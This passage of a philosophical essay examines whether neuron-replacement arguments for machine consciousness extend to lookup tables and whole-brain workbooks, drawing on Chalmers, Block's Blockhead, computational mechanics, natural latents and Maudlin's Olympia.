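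Schwitzgebel's objection about introspection by signals applies equally to chips and workbooks. So the arguments are about as strong for this visual region as for a single neuron.

### From one region to ten

Surgeons could then replace the other nine regions, one at a time. Zuboff suggests doing the same with his gadgets, and thinks each further replacement preserves experience for the same reason as the first.

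With larger steps, an opponent can claim that all experience vanishes at a single step, which would be strange if the step replaced one neuron but less strange if it replaced ten billion. The switch does not help here, because a person who lost all experience when somebody flipped it would not be conscious of the loss. Surgeons could avoid this problem by building up each workbook gradually, so that it takes over from one more neuron at a time. A sudden loss of experience at one of these stages would again look arbitrary.

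What the region does matters more than the number of neurons. Suppose, for simplicity, that one region produces all the woman's judgments about her experience, and that the surgeons replace it last. After nine replacements, that region still consists of neurons and receives the usual signals, so she judges that the game is bright and loud. If her experience has faded by then, she is conscious and badly mistaken, and both arguments apply as before.

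After the surgeons replace the last region, the woman's mouth still produces the words "what bright uniforms", but it is no longer obvious that anybody judges the uniforms to be bright. Chalmers holds that Joe keeps his old beliefs because his functional organization has not changed. In the woman's last region, that organization is gone. The workbook moves from one sheet to another, and nothing in this process corresponds to the steps by which she used to reach a judgment. Someone who thinks judgment requires such steps can say that she no longer judges anything about her experience. If so, she isn't wrong about it, and neither argument leads to the outcome Chalmers finds implausible.

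In a real brain, judgment probably depends on several regions working together. If so, the arguments would weaken gradually as workbooks replaced more of the processes that support judgment.

### Merging the tables

After ten replacements, the woman still has ten parts that exchange signals. The surgeons can now merge two neighbouring workbooks into one that exchanges the same signals with the other eight parts as the pair did. The merged workbook can produce the pair's joint output directly, without needing to pass signals between the two former regions. The surgeons can add a third region, then a fourth, until a single workbook connects her senses to her muscles.

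The dancing argument soon requires switching more of the system than Chalmers's limit allows. To compare the woman before and after a merger, the surgeons have to switch between the separate workbooks and the merged one. With two regions, they switch 20 per cent of the system. With three, they switch 30 per cent, which is more than the 20 or 25 per cent that Chalmers thinks might be acceptable. For the final merger, they have to switch the whole system.

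Starting with smaller regions only postpones the problem. If each region were 1 per cent of the brain, 25 of them could merge within the limit, but the next merger would exceed it. Adding even one small region to a large workbook would require the surgeons to rewrite the whole workbook, because what it should do next would then also depend on the added region's past. The switch would therefore have to exchange all of it.

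The fading argument does not rely on this limit, but it does require a conscious person who misjudges her own experience. Once the merged device contains the processes that support judgment, the parts left outside do not help meet this requirement, because her eyes, nerves and muscles receive the usual signals from the device but do not judge anything.

The original series of chips does not have this problem. Chips also end up carrying out all of the system's judgment, but each chip replaces one neuron and affects the others as that neuron did. A functional account of judgment therefore gives us reason to say that the silicon system still judges. To say the same of the merged workbook, we would need an account on which judgment depends only on how the whole system responds to its inputs.

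### Clerks who keep records

Chalmers also describes a merger. In his story, homunculi, or tiny people, "double up" on a brain's tasks until a single clerk does everything. He thinks the final system would have experiences, but this doesn't commit him to accepting the whole-brain workbook, because the clerk still has a written record for each component.

In the lamp device from the first section, a clerk who does the work of both relays keeps two slips of paper, one for A and one for B. At each step, she reads both slips and updates them according to the rules. If someone secretly changes slip A from 0 to 1, she flips slip B at the next step, just as relay B would have flipped if someone had tampered with relay A. The slips affect each other as the relays did, but through the clerk.

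Another clerk keeps a single slip with the letter P, Q, R or S. Like the box with the dial, she has nothing that represents A alone, so changing A requires rewriting the state of the whole device.

Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, also has homunculi take over the work of neurons, and he too preserves this information. The homunculi always know what state each replaced neuron would have been in, and therefore what message it would have sent to the neurons they still have to adjust. Cuda also anticipates the worry that, after some number of operations, the patient has become an unconscious robot or a different conscious being. That worry is small when workers double up, because each step removes one worker and keeps all the records, but it is much greater when they merge workbooks.

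The table below compares the systems, taking a brain to have 10¹¹ neurons.

| System | Parts or records with their own states | Isomorph of the brain at the level of neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, one per neuron | 10¹¹ | yes |
| One clerk with a record for each neuron | 10¹¹ | yes |
| Ten regional workbooks | 10 | no |
| One workbook for the whole brain | 1 | no |

A system can keep the organization even if it uses a lookup table. Suppose the clerk writes the state of the lamp device as two digits, such as 10, and looks up the next pair in a table with four rows. Each digit has its own place on the paper and the same effects as the relay it stands for, so the system satisfies Chalmers's definition (unless he also requires a uniform mechanism, as he has suggested). If she replaces each pair with a single arbitrary letter, the system no longer satisfies the definition.

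It may seem absurd that a person's experience could depend on how a clerk labels the rows of a table. Chalmers can reply that the labels affect what causes what. If the clerk uses one mark for every neuron, changing a mark has the same consequences as changing the corresponding neuron's state. If she uses an arbitrary code number for each state of the whole brain, changing a digit takes her to an unrelated state. This is a real causal difference, but opponents may doubt that it is big enough to decide whether the system is conscious.

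### Block's conversation machine

The best-known lookup machine comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block used it to argue against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. This idea grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that somebody could type in an hour, keeping only those in which at least one party makes sense. They might base that party's replies on how Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block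 concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

He also estimates its size. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and he supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block mentions a more economical machine that stores conversations as a branching tree, with one reply prepared for each remark by the judge. If the judge contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, the same figures give about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is still far too many.

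The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions that people often treat this machine, nicknamed Blockhead, as a knockdown objection to Turing's test. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his diagnosis and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the machine does not behave exactly as an intelligent person would. This reply has less force against Pelczar's workbook, because Pelczar stipulates that the workbook gives the body all the behavioural dispositions the original brain would have.

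Block extends his machine to a robot that acts like a person in every situation. He argues that Martians with eyes like film cameras could be intelligent. Such eyes can deliver only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, so programmers could list a response to each one, as they did for typed remarks.

He also describes a computer that records the current state of every neuron in a person's brain and calculates how those states will change. He doubts that this machine would be intelligent either. Chalmers can treat it differently from Blockhead, which has no records of individual neurons. If the computer's records affect one another as the neurons do, it resembles the clerk who keeps one record per neuron.

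### Do the arguments prove too much?

One objection is that the replacement arguments prove too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something false. Critics argue that if the arguments work for neurons, they also work for regions and then for the whole brain, so Blockhead would have human experiences. They deny that it does, and conclude that the arguments must already fail for neurons.

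One reply is that Blockhead is physically impossible. Block needed only a logically possible machine to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence, whereas Chalmers is concerned with what the laws of nature allow. Block suggests that the laws might allow Blockhead if matter were infinitely divisible, since a small space could then hold unlimited information, but that is a large assumption. However, a workbook for a single neuron would also be impossibly large. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each of which either receives a signal or does not in a given millisecond, could receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or about 10³⁰¹. Chalmers also says that a lack of room for the chips should not weaken his thought experiments.

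The objection does not have to rely on lookup tables. Pelczar considers artificial neural networks the more interesting possibility, because a network could match a brain's responses with very different internal wiring. Such a network might be small enough to exist, and it would raise the same question about experience.

Pelczar accepts the conclusion that the objection treats as absurd. He argues that the wiring between a brain's inputs and outputs makes no difference to its mental properties, so a Blockhead counterpart of you would have a mind indistinguishable from yours. He argues for this first in the case of thought and belief, then extends it to experience with a version of Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. Like Chalmers, he takes the link with experience to be a matter of natural law, not logic.

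Pelczar's view of belief would remove one of the obstacles to merging. He argues that our beliefs and desires are whatever is primarily responsible for our behaviour and behavioural dispositions. By this he means their immediate causes, which he identifies with features of the brain's inputs and outputs. If belief depends only on how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, a merged workbook believes everything the woman used to believe. An opponent can doubt that belief has to be so closely tied to behaviour, because people's beliefs also lead them to further beliefs, sometimes long before they do anything. A workbook can produce the right final action without any state that plays the role of the intermediate thoughts.

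Pelczar quotes a related objection from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. They think a machine that works by lookup lacks the right causal dependencies between its earlier and later states. Nearly everything about it is already written down, and only its place in the table changes. Pelczar thinks none of the reasons for requiring a particular kind of internal wiring is adequate.

Pelczar also considers surgery on a part of the brain whose state shows whether a person believes something. Surgeons reverse that state but also change the part's connections, so that the rest of the brain carries on as before. Pelczar says the person's belief has not changed. He compares the altered part to a wooden rod that normally spins a magnet. Turning the rod has always produced an electrical field, but it no longer does so if the rod comes loose. His conclusion is plausible for one part, because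 the rest of the brain still uses that part's signals in the same way. It does not follow that a system could have beliefs if all its parts were replaced by a single table.

The same gap undermines the "proves too much" objection. Even if each region can be replaced while the others stay in place, one device may not be able to replace them all at once. Pelczar could close the gap by showing that a whole-brain workbook makes judgments, but switching between it and a brain would still replace nearly the whole system. An opponent could say that the switch creates a new subject or leaves none, so no one persists through it who could fail to notice a change in their experience.

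Chalmers can therefore keep his arguments without accepting that Blockhead is conscious. He would find it harder to deny that the woman with one visual workbook sees bright yellow, even though her brain is no longer an isomorph of a normal one at the level of neurons. The reasoning that supports his principle for neurons also supports treating a visual region as a single component, as long as judgment happens elsewhere and the region is a small enough part of the brain.

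## Causal states and other minimal predictive descriptions

The workbook that replaced a whole brain may contain unnecessary sheets. Suppose that every sequence of inputs would produce the same outputs whether the computer started from sheet 12 or sheet 40. The surgeons could then delete sheet 40 and send the computer to sheet 12 instead, and nobody watching the woman's behaviour could tell. Removing all such duplicates, along with any sheets the computer never reaches, would leave the smallest workbook that behaves in the same way.

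Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, does something similar for systems whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. It starts from a record of observations rather than a machine, and yields a minimal predictive description, the smallest set of states that predicts the chosen observations as well as their full history does. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the theory's basic ideas in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the theorems most relevant here in *Computational Mechanics* (1999).

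### Pasts that predict the same future

Suppose a system produces one symbol at each step. Call the sequence of symbols so far a past, and the sequence still to come a future. Two pasts p and q are equivalent if

P(future | p) = P(future | q)

for every possible future, however long. A causal state is a class of equivalent pasts, so it contains all the pasts that give one particular set of predictions.

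Shalizi and Crutchfield suggest building the classes in stages. The first stage groups pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Later stages split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the resulting groups, whose members give the same probabilities for futures of every length.

The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, for the same reason that the current group and input determine the next group in the one-component automaton for behaviour.

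Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in the weakest sense they can. In this sense, which they take from David Hume, one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first, or follows it with a fixed probability. The film of the two clerks' flags has causal states in this sense, although no flag on the screen moves another. Chalmers's functional organization requires more, because its rules must hold even for combinations of states that never occur.

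### A sequence with no two 1s in a row

Take a source that produces 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, the next symbol is always 0. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states:

- A contains all the pasts that end in 0.
- B contains all the pasts that end in 1.

From A, the source produces a 0 and stays in A half the time, and produces a 1 and moves to B the other half. From B, it always produces a 0 and returns to A. It therefore spends half as much time in B as in A, so the probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

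The entropy of a set of states measures how uncertain one is, on average, about which state the system is in. For states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Here the entropy is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

Shalizi and Crutchfield call this number the statistical complexity of the process and interpret it as the average amount of information the process stores about its past.

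*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) uses the same example with the 0s and 1s exchanged, and compares it with the Even Process, in which 1s come only in blocks of even length. After an even number of 1s, or none, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After an odd number, it is always 1. Like the first process, this one has two causal states, with the same probabilities and entropy. But its causal states can summarize an unlimited stretch of the past. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to identify the current state, because one may have to count back through a very long run of 1s to the last 0.

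An observer who starts watching the Even Process in the middle of a run of 1s cannot tell which state it is in until a 0 appears. The theory has additional states, called transient states, for observers who have seen only a limited stretch of the process. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes these states as reflecting the computational effort an observer needs to synchronize with the process.

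### Why no other grouping does better

One could group pasts in many other ways. The table compares three groupings for the source that never produces two 1s in a row.

| How one groups the pasts | Number of groups | Entropy of the groups (bits) | Average uncertainty about the next symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 0 | 0.918 |
| By the last symbol (causal states) | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
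| By the last two symbols | 3 | 1.585 | 0.667 |

With a single group, one can only predict a 1 with probability 1/3 at every step. The causal states do better, because in state B there is no uncertainty at all. Grouping by the last two symbols requires more memory and improves nothing. (Barnett and Crutchfield print 0.918 instead of 0.667 for the causal states, but their own formula gives 2/3 of a bit.)

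Shalizi and Crutchfield prove three general results. The first, sufficiency, is that the causal states predict futures of every length as well as the full past does. No grouping of pasts can predict better than the full past, because the past determines its group, so knowing the group adds no information. Grouping pasts into causal states loses no predictive information, because each state gives the same predictions as every past it contains.

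Their minimality theorem states that no grouping of pasts that predicts as well as the causal states has a lower entropy. Suppose another grouping put pasts from two causal states in the same group. Its prediction for that group would be a weighted average of two different sets of probabilities, which is always more uncertain than the average uncertainty of the two sets. The grouping would then predict less well, as the single group in the table does. To predict as well as the causal states, a grouping must therefore keep each of its groups inside one causal state. It can subdivide causal states but not merge them, and subdividing never lowers the entropy.

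The same argument shows that the causal states are unique. If another description predicts as well as the causal states and has the same entropy, it cannot subdivide any of them, so it must group pasts in the same way, except for pasts whose total probability is zero.

The minimality theorem applies to predicting futures of all lengths. If two causal states differ only in their predictions for the eleventh symbol, a description that merges them is simpler and predicts the next ten symbols equally well. The proofs also assume that symbols and time steps are discrete, and that the probabilities are known exactly and do not change over time. Shalizi and Crutchfield think it likely that many of their results extend to continuous quantities. They are less sure how meaningful an extension to changing probabilities would be, which is a difficulty for applying the results to people, who change as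 they learn and age.

*Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017) argues that most of the theory's concepts already existed under other names and that several published methods for finding causal states are incorrect. The complaint about names has some merit, since Shalizi (2006) himself lists several relatives of the causal state in lecture slides on model discovery, including one that the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1971 in his work on explanation. But the criticism mainly concerns credit and technique, and the argument for the three theorems doesn't depend on either.

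### Systems with inputs

A person responds to the world, so a useful description has to cover what she would do in different circumstances. Barnett and Crutchfield extend causal states to systems with inputs by letting a past include both the inputs and the outputs so far. Two such pasts are equivalent if

P(future outputs | future inputs, p) = P(future outputs | future inputs, q)

for every sequence of future inputs. The description has to predict what the system does with its inputs, but it does not have to predict the inputs themselves. Barnett and Crutchfield prove sufficiency, minimality and uniqueness for these states too.

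The entropy now depends on the system's inputs. One of their example systems outputs 1 only if the current and previous inputs are both 0. It has two causal states, since it only needs to retain the previous input. If every input is 1, it is always in the same state and the entropy is 0. If the inputs are tosses of a fair coin, it spends half its time in each state and the entropy is 1 bit.

The lamp device from the first section has four causal states. The record of button and lamp reveals the current values of both components. A is 1 if somebody pressed the button at the last step. The lamp shows B's value one step ago, and the button input before last shows whether B has flipped since. Each past therefore leads to one of the rows P, Q, R and S.

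No two of these rows are equivalent. P and R both lead to the lamp being off at the next step. If nobody presses the button, the lamp then stays off from P but comes on at the second step from R. Q and S similarly lead to the same output at the next step and different outputs at the one after. So the causal states are the states of the finite-state automaton in the first section, with one label for the whole device. If somebody presses the button at random, with probability 1/2 at each step, the four states are equally likely and their entropy is 2 bits.

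Shalizi and Crutchfield compare their procedure to an older one that computer scientists use to shrink a finite-state automaton. The older procedure first groups the automaton's states by their immediate output, which for the lamp device gives {P, R} and {Q, S}. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input. With the button free, P stays at P but R moves to Q, so P and R must be separated, and so must Q and S. The procedure stops when no group needs splitting. If the device had a third component, C, that flipped at every press and affected nothing else, it would have eight joint states, which the procedure would merge into the same four, removing C from the description.

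For systems without randomness, the two constructions agree, apart from states that no past could lead to. They can differ when there is noise. Suppose a woman silently thinks of a number, and random activity in her brain determines whether it is seven or eight. Nothing she has done reveals which, but she will answer truthfully if somebody asks. The older procedure, applied to her inner states, would separate the two possibilities because they lead to different answers. But causal states are classes of observed pasts, and her past inputs and outputs are the same in both cases, so she is in the same causal state, which gives each answer a probability of 1/2. Her causal state reflects the number only after she gives some outward sign of it.

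### What one chooses to observe

The uniqueness theorem holds for a given set of observations, and a different set of observations of the same system can give very different states. Suppose again that somebody presses the lamp device's button at random, and an observer records only the lamp. At each step, B flips or stays put with equal probability, so the lamp goes on and off like a series of coin tosses. Every past gives the same predictions, so there is one causal state, with an entropy of 0. If the observer records the button as well, there are four states and an entropy of 2 bits.

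Shalizi and Crutchfield want a process to "describe itself, on its own terms", without assumptions about its structure. But they acknowledge that it can do so only through measurements, which may be impoverished. *What Is a Macrostate?* likewise describes the aim as finding the coarsest grouping of histories that captures all the available information about the recorded series. The theory doesn't determine what to record, so researchers must choose that first.

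Suppose first that the record of a conscious person contains only her behaviour, with sensory stimulation as input and her movements and speech as output. Two pasts then belong to the same causal state if, for any future stimulation, she would be equally likely to behave in any given way after either past. A behavioural duplicate has the same causal states, whether it contains neurons, chips or one enormous workbook. An experience that had no effect on how she might later behave would make no difference to the description.

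Suppose instead that instruments record every neuron's firing, millisecond by millisecond, along with her sensory input. Two pasts that lead to the same behaviour through different firing now belong to different causal states. The chemistry inside the neurons still matters only through its effects on firing. If earlier activity has strengthened a synapse, the record of that activity helps predict what happens next, so the causal state reflects the synapse's strength even though no instrument measured it. A chemical change that earlier firing does not help predict appears as noise. A silicon brain whose chips fired with the same probabilities as her neurons in all circumstances would have the same causal states, whatever happened inside each chip.

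At the other extreme, the record could contain the full physical state of her body at each moment. If that state and her later inputs fix the probabilities of everything that follows, earlier states add nothing to the prediction. Suppose also that the laws never take two different physical states to the same one under the same inputs. Then each physical state has its own future, so the causal states correspond one to one with the physical states. In this idealized case, the minimal predictive description omits only how she came to be in her present condition.

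Each of the three descriptions is minimal and unique for its own observations. The proposal that a person's experience depends on her causal states could therefore mean behaviourism, a claim about neurons, or the uncontroversial claim that perfect physical duplicates have the same experiences, depending on which observations define those states.

### Natural latents

Causal states summarize the past in order to predict the future. John Wentworth and David Lorell look for a different kind of summary, a variable that captures what several parts of the world have in common. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain the observations without being one of them, such as the unknown bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural over a set of parts if it meets two conditions:

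- Mediation: given the value of the variable, the parts are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to determine the variable.

Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant chunk. So the temperature is, to a close approximation, a natural latent.

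The redundancy condition is hard to meet when there are many parts. A single roll of a biased die gives little information about its bias, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. A weaker condition would require only that the variable can be recovered when any one part is missing. With two parts, the weaker and stronger conditions are the same, so Wentworth and Lorell get a better approximation by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

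Here is an example in which both conditions hold exactly. Someone tosses a coin and writes the result at the top of two cards. She then tosses another coin for each card and writes its result at the bottom. The two cards together carry 3 bits, one for each toss. The result at the top is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and the cards have nothing else in common. The result at the bottom of the first card cannot be part of any natural latent, because it can't be inferred from the second card. In general, the redundancy condition excludes information found in only one part.

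Wentworth and Lorell exclude this information on purpose, because they want to know when two models of the world must share a concept. Two models can make exactly the same predictions with very different internal variables, a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine drew attention to. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities for two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's variable must determine the value of Alice's, whatever else Bob's contains.

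The proof is short in the exact case. One can compute Alice's variable from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed values are too. But these values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each of them. This is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell hope such results will help explain how people from different cultures, people and AI systems, or successive scientific theories can share concepts.

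A natural latent does not always exist. Suppose the first card records a coin toss, and the second carries only a copy of that record, which is wrong one time in ten. No information about the toss can be read with certainty from each card alone, so only a constant satisfies redundancy. But a constant does not explain why the cards usually agree, so it fails mediation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions of their theorems, which they expect to be the useful ones in practice.

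One can treat a system's past and future as two parts and ask whether its causal state is a natural latent between them. The causal state always satisfies mediation, since once it is known, the past does not help further in predicting the future. The past also determines the causal state by definition, but the future may not. In the sequence with no two 1s in a row, if the next symbol is a 0, the source could have been in either A or B, and later symbols do not help tell which, so the causal state is not a natural latent. In the Even Process, the causal state is a natural latent because the future does determine it. The number of 1s before the next 0 is even from one state and odd from the other.

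If the parts are the components of a system at a single moment, a natural latent can miss nearly everything about how the system works. When somebody presses the lamp device's button at random, the current values of A and B are independent of each other. A constant then satisfies both conditions, and by the theorem any other natural latent must also be constant, so it contains none of the 2 bits needed to predict the lamp. This makes natural latents a poor candidate for what fixes experience, though it is not a flaw in a method for finding shared concepts. If the parts are regions of a brain, a natural latent would omit anything that only one region registered, such as a fine visual detail, even if the person was attending to it and about to describe it.

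## What a minimal description of a whole system leaves out

A natural latent leaves out information found in only one part of a system. Causal states keep much more, because they have to predict everything in the record the observer chose. Very different systems can still have the same causal states, and the question is whether they would also have the same experience.

### A test for descriptions

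A description fixes experience only if all systems that share it have the same experience. Let D(x) be the description of a system x at a given moment, and E(x) its experience. Then D fixes E if, for any two systems x and y that the laws of nature allow,

D(x) = D(y) implies E(x) = E(y)

Philosophers also put this by saying that experience supervenes on whatever D describes. D fails if even one pair of systems has the same description but different experiences. Showing that D passes is harder, because it requires a reason to think no such pair exists.

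In Chalmers's replacement stories, each chip has the same local function as the neuron it replaces, so every system in the series has the same part-by-part description at the level of neurons and chips. If his arguments succeed, systems that share this description have the same experience. A minimal predictive description usually leaves out some of this detail, so systems with several different organizations share it. It would fix experience only if all those systems had the same experience, and comparing systems that match part for part cannot establish that.

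### States that never affect the output

Take a machine with two parts, each of which holds one bit. Call the bits a and b. At every step the machine receives an input bit, u. The expression "a XOR b" stands for 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The machine follows three rules:

new a = b XOR u

new b = a

output = a XOR b

Since each part takes its next value from the other, call this the crossed machine. It has four states:

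| State | a, b | Next state if u = 0 | Next state if u = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0, 0 | W | Y | 0 |
| X | 0, 1 | Y | W | 1 |
| Y | 1, 0 | X | Z | 1 |
| Z | 1, 1 | Z | X | 0 |

Now let p be the parity of the two bits, p = a XOR b, which is also the output. At the next step,

new p = (b XOR u) XOR a = p XOR u

Anyone who knows the current parity can therefore predict every later output from the inputs, whether a parity of 0 comes from two 0s or two 1s. If an observer records only inputs and outputs, W and Z belong to one causal state, and X and Y to another. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, the four original states are equally likely and have an entropy of 2 bits, while the two causal states have an entropy of 1 bit.

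A much simpler device has the same two causal states. It has one part, which flips when u is 1, stays the same when u is 0, and outputs its value. Given the right starting value, this toggle produces the same outputs as the crossed machine for every sequence of inputs. We don't have to assume that either device feels anything. But if this kind of description fixed experience, a conscious system organized like the crossed machine would have to have exactly the same experiences as one organized like the toggle.

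A minimal description can leave out any amount of detail in this way. Suppose 1,000 bits form a ring in which each bit copies its neighbour at every step, and one of them also flips its copy when u is 1. If the output is the parity of the whole ring, the same toggle predicts it perfectly, so the minimal description merges the ring's 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states into two.

The other 999 bits are irrelevant to the ring's output, but whether they are irrelevant to experience is disputed, and the replacement arguments do not settle it. A chip that replaces part a in the crossed machine must still supply b with the right value, so both bits survive. Reducing the machine to the toggle would require removing both parts at once. As with the visual workbook, that is acceptable if the machine is a small module in a larger brain, but if the machine is the whole system, nothing outside it is left to judge the experience.

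### The same states, divided differently

Suppose instruments now record both bits. Each of the four states shows up differently in the record, so there are again four causal states, with an entropy of 2 bits. But this description contains only the states W, X, Y and Z and the transitions between them, and these do not determine what the system's parts are.

To see this, label each state with the pair (p, a) instead of (a, b). The new label contains just as much information, since b = p XOR a. The rules become:

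new p = p XOR u

new a = b XOR u = p XOR a XOR u

Under the new labels, W is 0, 0; X is 1, 0; Y is 1, 1; and Z is 0, 1. All eight transitions in the table stay the same. An engineer could use these rules to build what I will call the parity machine, with one physical part that holds p and another that holds a. A fixed dictionary translates a record of its two parts into a record of the crossed machine's two parts, and after translation the two machines have the same causal states and transitions.

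The causal organization is different, though:

| | Crossed machine | Parity machine |
|---|---|---|
| Physical parts | a and b | p and a |
| Next values depend on | a: on b and u; b: on a | p: on p and u; a: on p, a and u |
| Effect on the output if somebody flips a | every later output is reversed | none |

In the crossed machine, the two parts influence each other. In the parity machine, p influences a, but a does not influence p. No choice of inputs will reveal this difference, but tampering with a part will. If both machines are in state W and someone flips the part that holds a, the crossed machine goes to Y and the parity machine goes to Z. The four-state automaton correctly predicts what follows from Y and from Z, but it does not specify which of them flipping a leads to.

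A third machine, whose parts hold p and b, also fits. Its new b is p XOR b, and the input reaches only p. These three machines cover every way to represent four states with two two-valued parts, if we ignore the order of the parts and the names of their values. Eight states can be represented with three such parts in 840 ways, and sixteen states with four parts in about 54 billion. Most of these would give the parts very complicated rules, but the automaton alone does not exclude them.

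Chalmers's rule that each component must have its own physical region does exclude them for a given machine. No region of the crossed machine holds p, because p depends on both parts together. So on his account, the crossed machine and the parity machine implement the same finite-state automaton but different combinatorial-state automata. They are not functional isomorphs at the level of their parts, and the invariance principle does not imply that systems related in this way have the same experience.

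No series of replacements can end in the parity machine. A substitute for b has to receive the value of a and send back the value of b, so whatever is inside it, b still depends on a and a still depends on b. The same holds after every further replacement, whereas p does not depend on a.

Suppose the engineer forces the change by replacing the part that holds b with the part that holds p and adding a wire to carry u. The part that holds a still follows its old rule, so it combines its neighbour's value with u. That value is now p, so the new a is p XOR u, which is also the new p. From then on the two parts always agree, and the old output unit, which compares them, gives 0 whatever the input. This half-converted machine behaves like neither of the others. Chalmers's argument, by contrast, depends on Joe behaving normally at every stage.

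The engineer could make the change safely by replacing both parts at the same time. As with the toggle, though, this helps only if the two parts form a small module in someone's brain.

### Transitions that never occur

So far the observer has seen the machine respond to both inputs. Suppose instead that the crossed machine starts in X and u is always 0. The machine then alternates between X and Y, and its output is always 1. An observer who records both bits finds a cycle of two states. This process uses two of the eight transitions in the table, and a clock that alternates between two positions would match it.

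In principle, causal states for systems with inputs cover every sequence of future inputs. But a record in which the input u is never 1 does not determine what the machine would do if u were 1. Finding that out takes another method, such as setting u to 1 and watching. A minimal description based only on what happened can therefore omit most of what the machine would have done under other inputs.

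Chalmers considers this omission serious because an implementation must also get the unused transitions right. He remarks that a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system. He adds that even if fatalists are right and each person's life can follow only one path, that path does not fully describe the person, who would have functioned differently if the world had been slightly different.

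If experience depends on unused possibilities, the crossed machine and the clock differ in a way that could affect experience, and a description that treats them alike fails the test. But critics of computational theories of mind have argued that unused possibilities cannot affect what a system is experiencing now.

### Maudlin's Olympia

The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asked how little a machine could physically do while running a program that was supposed to produce, say, a toothache. He argued that three claims cannot all be true:

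- Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has the toothache.
- A machine can have the toothache only if it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
- Two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during that period.

He starts with a machine called Klara, which stores its data in a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Since he knows how this particular run will go, he can arrange the troughs in the order Klara will visit them. If Klara has to return to a trough, he puts a second one further along and connects the two with a pipe.

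An arm can now do Klara's work. It moves along the row and fills or empties each trough as Klara would have. Nobody would call this an interesting computation, because the arm ignores what the troughs contain and would do the same with any other data.

The arm alone can't respond correctly to other data, so Maudlin then gives each trough a float and its own copy of Klara, jammed in the state Klara would have reached at that point. If the water level isn't as expected, the float moves and pulls a chain that frees the copy, which takes over while the arm stops. The whole machine, which he calls Olympia, responds correctly to any data, so it is running Klara's program. Yet on the expected data the arm does everything, and the copies of Klara stand motionless.

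If running the right program is enough for experience, Olympia has a toothache. Disconnecting the motionless copies doesn't change the physical activity, so if experience depends only on physical activity, the toothache should remain. But the arm alone carries out no nontrivial computation, so it cannot have a toothache. Maudlin keeps the claim about physical activity and concludes that running a program is not enough for experience.

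Maudlin uses a pinball table to answer a defender of computation who might say that removing the copies does change the physical activity, because different things would have happened with other data. If someone removes pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although a different shot would now go differently. He also describes a smaller change to Olympia, in which somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each jammed copy. The metal touches nothing, but it would stop the copy from running if a chain ever released it. He argues that even someone who thinks experience depends on more than current activity has to explain how untouched pieces of metal could end a toothache.

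*Conscious Computations*, a reply to Maudlin, argues that he confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. The two do differ, since an algorithm covers every input and a run involves only one. But if experience depended only on the steps a machine actually takes, it would be hard to deny that the arm has the toothache.

Olympia is also awkward for the invariance principle. If the program simulates a brain and each neuron has its own group of troughs, Olympia resembles the clerk who keeps a record for each neuron, and Chalmers's definition seems to count it as an isomorph of the brain. His suggested requirement of a uniform mechanism might exclude it, because the arm causes a transition on one occasion and a copy of Klara causes the same transition on another.

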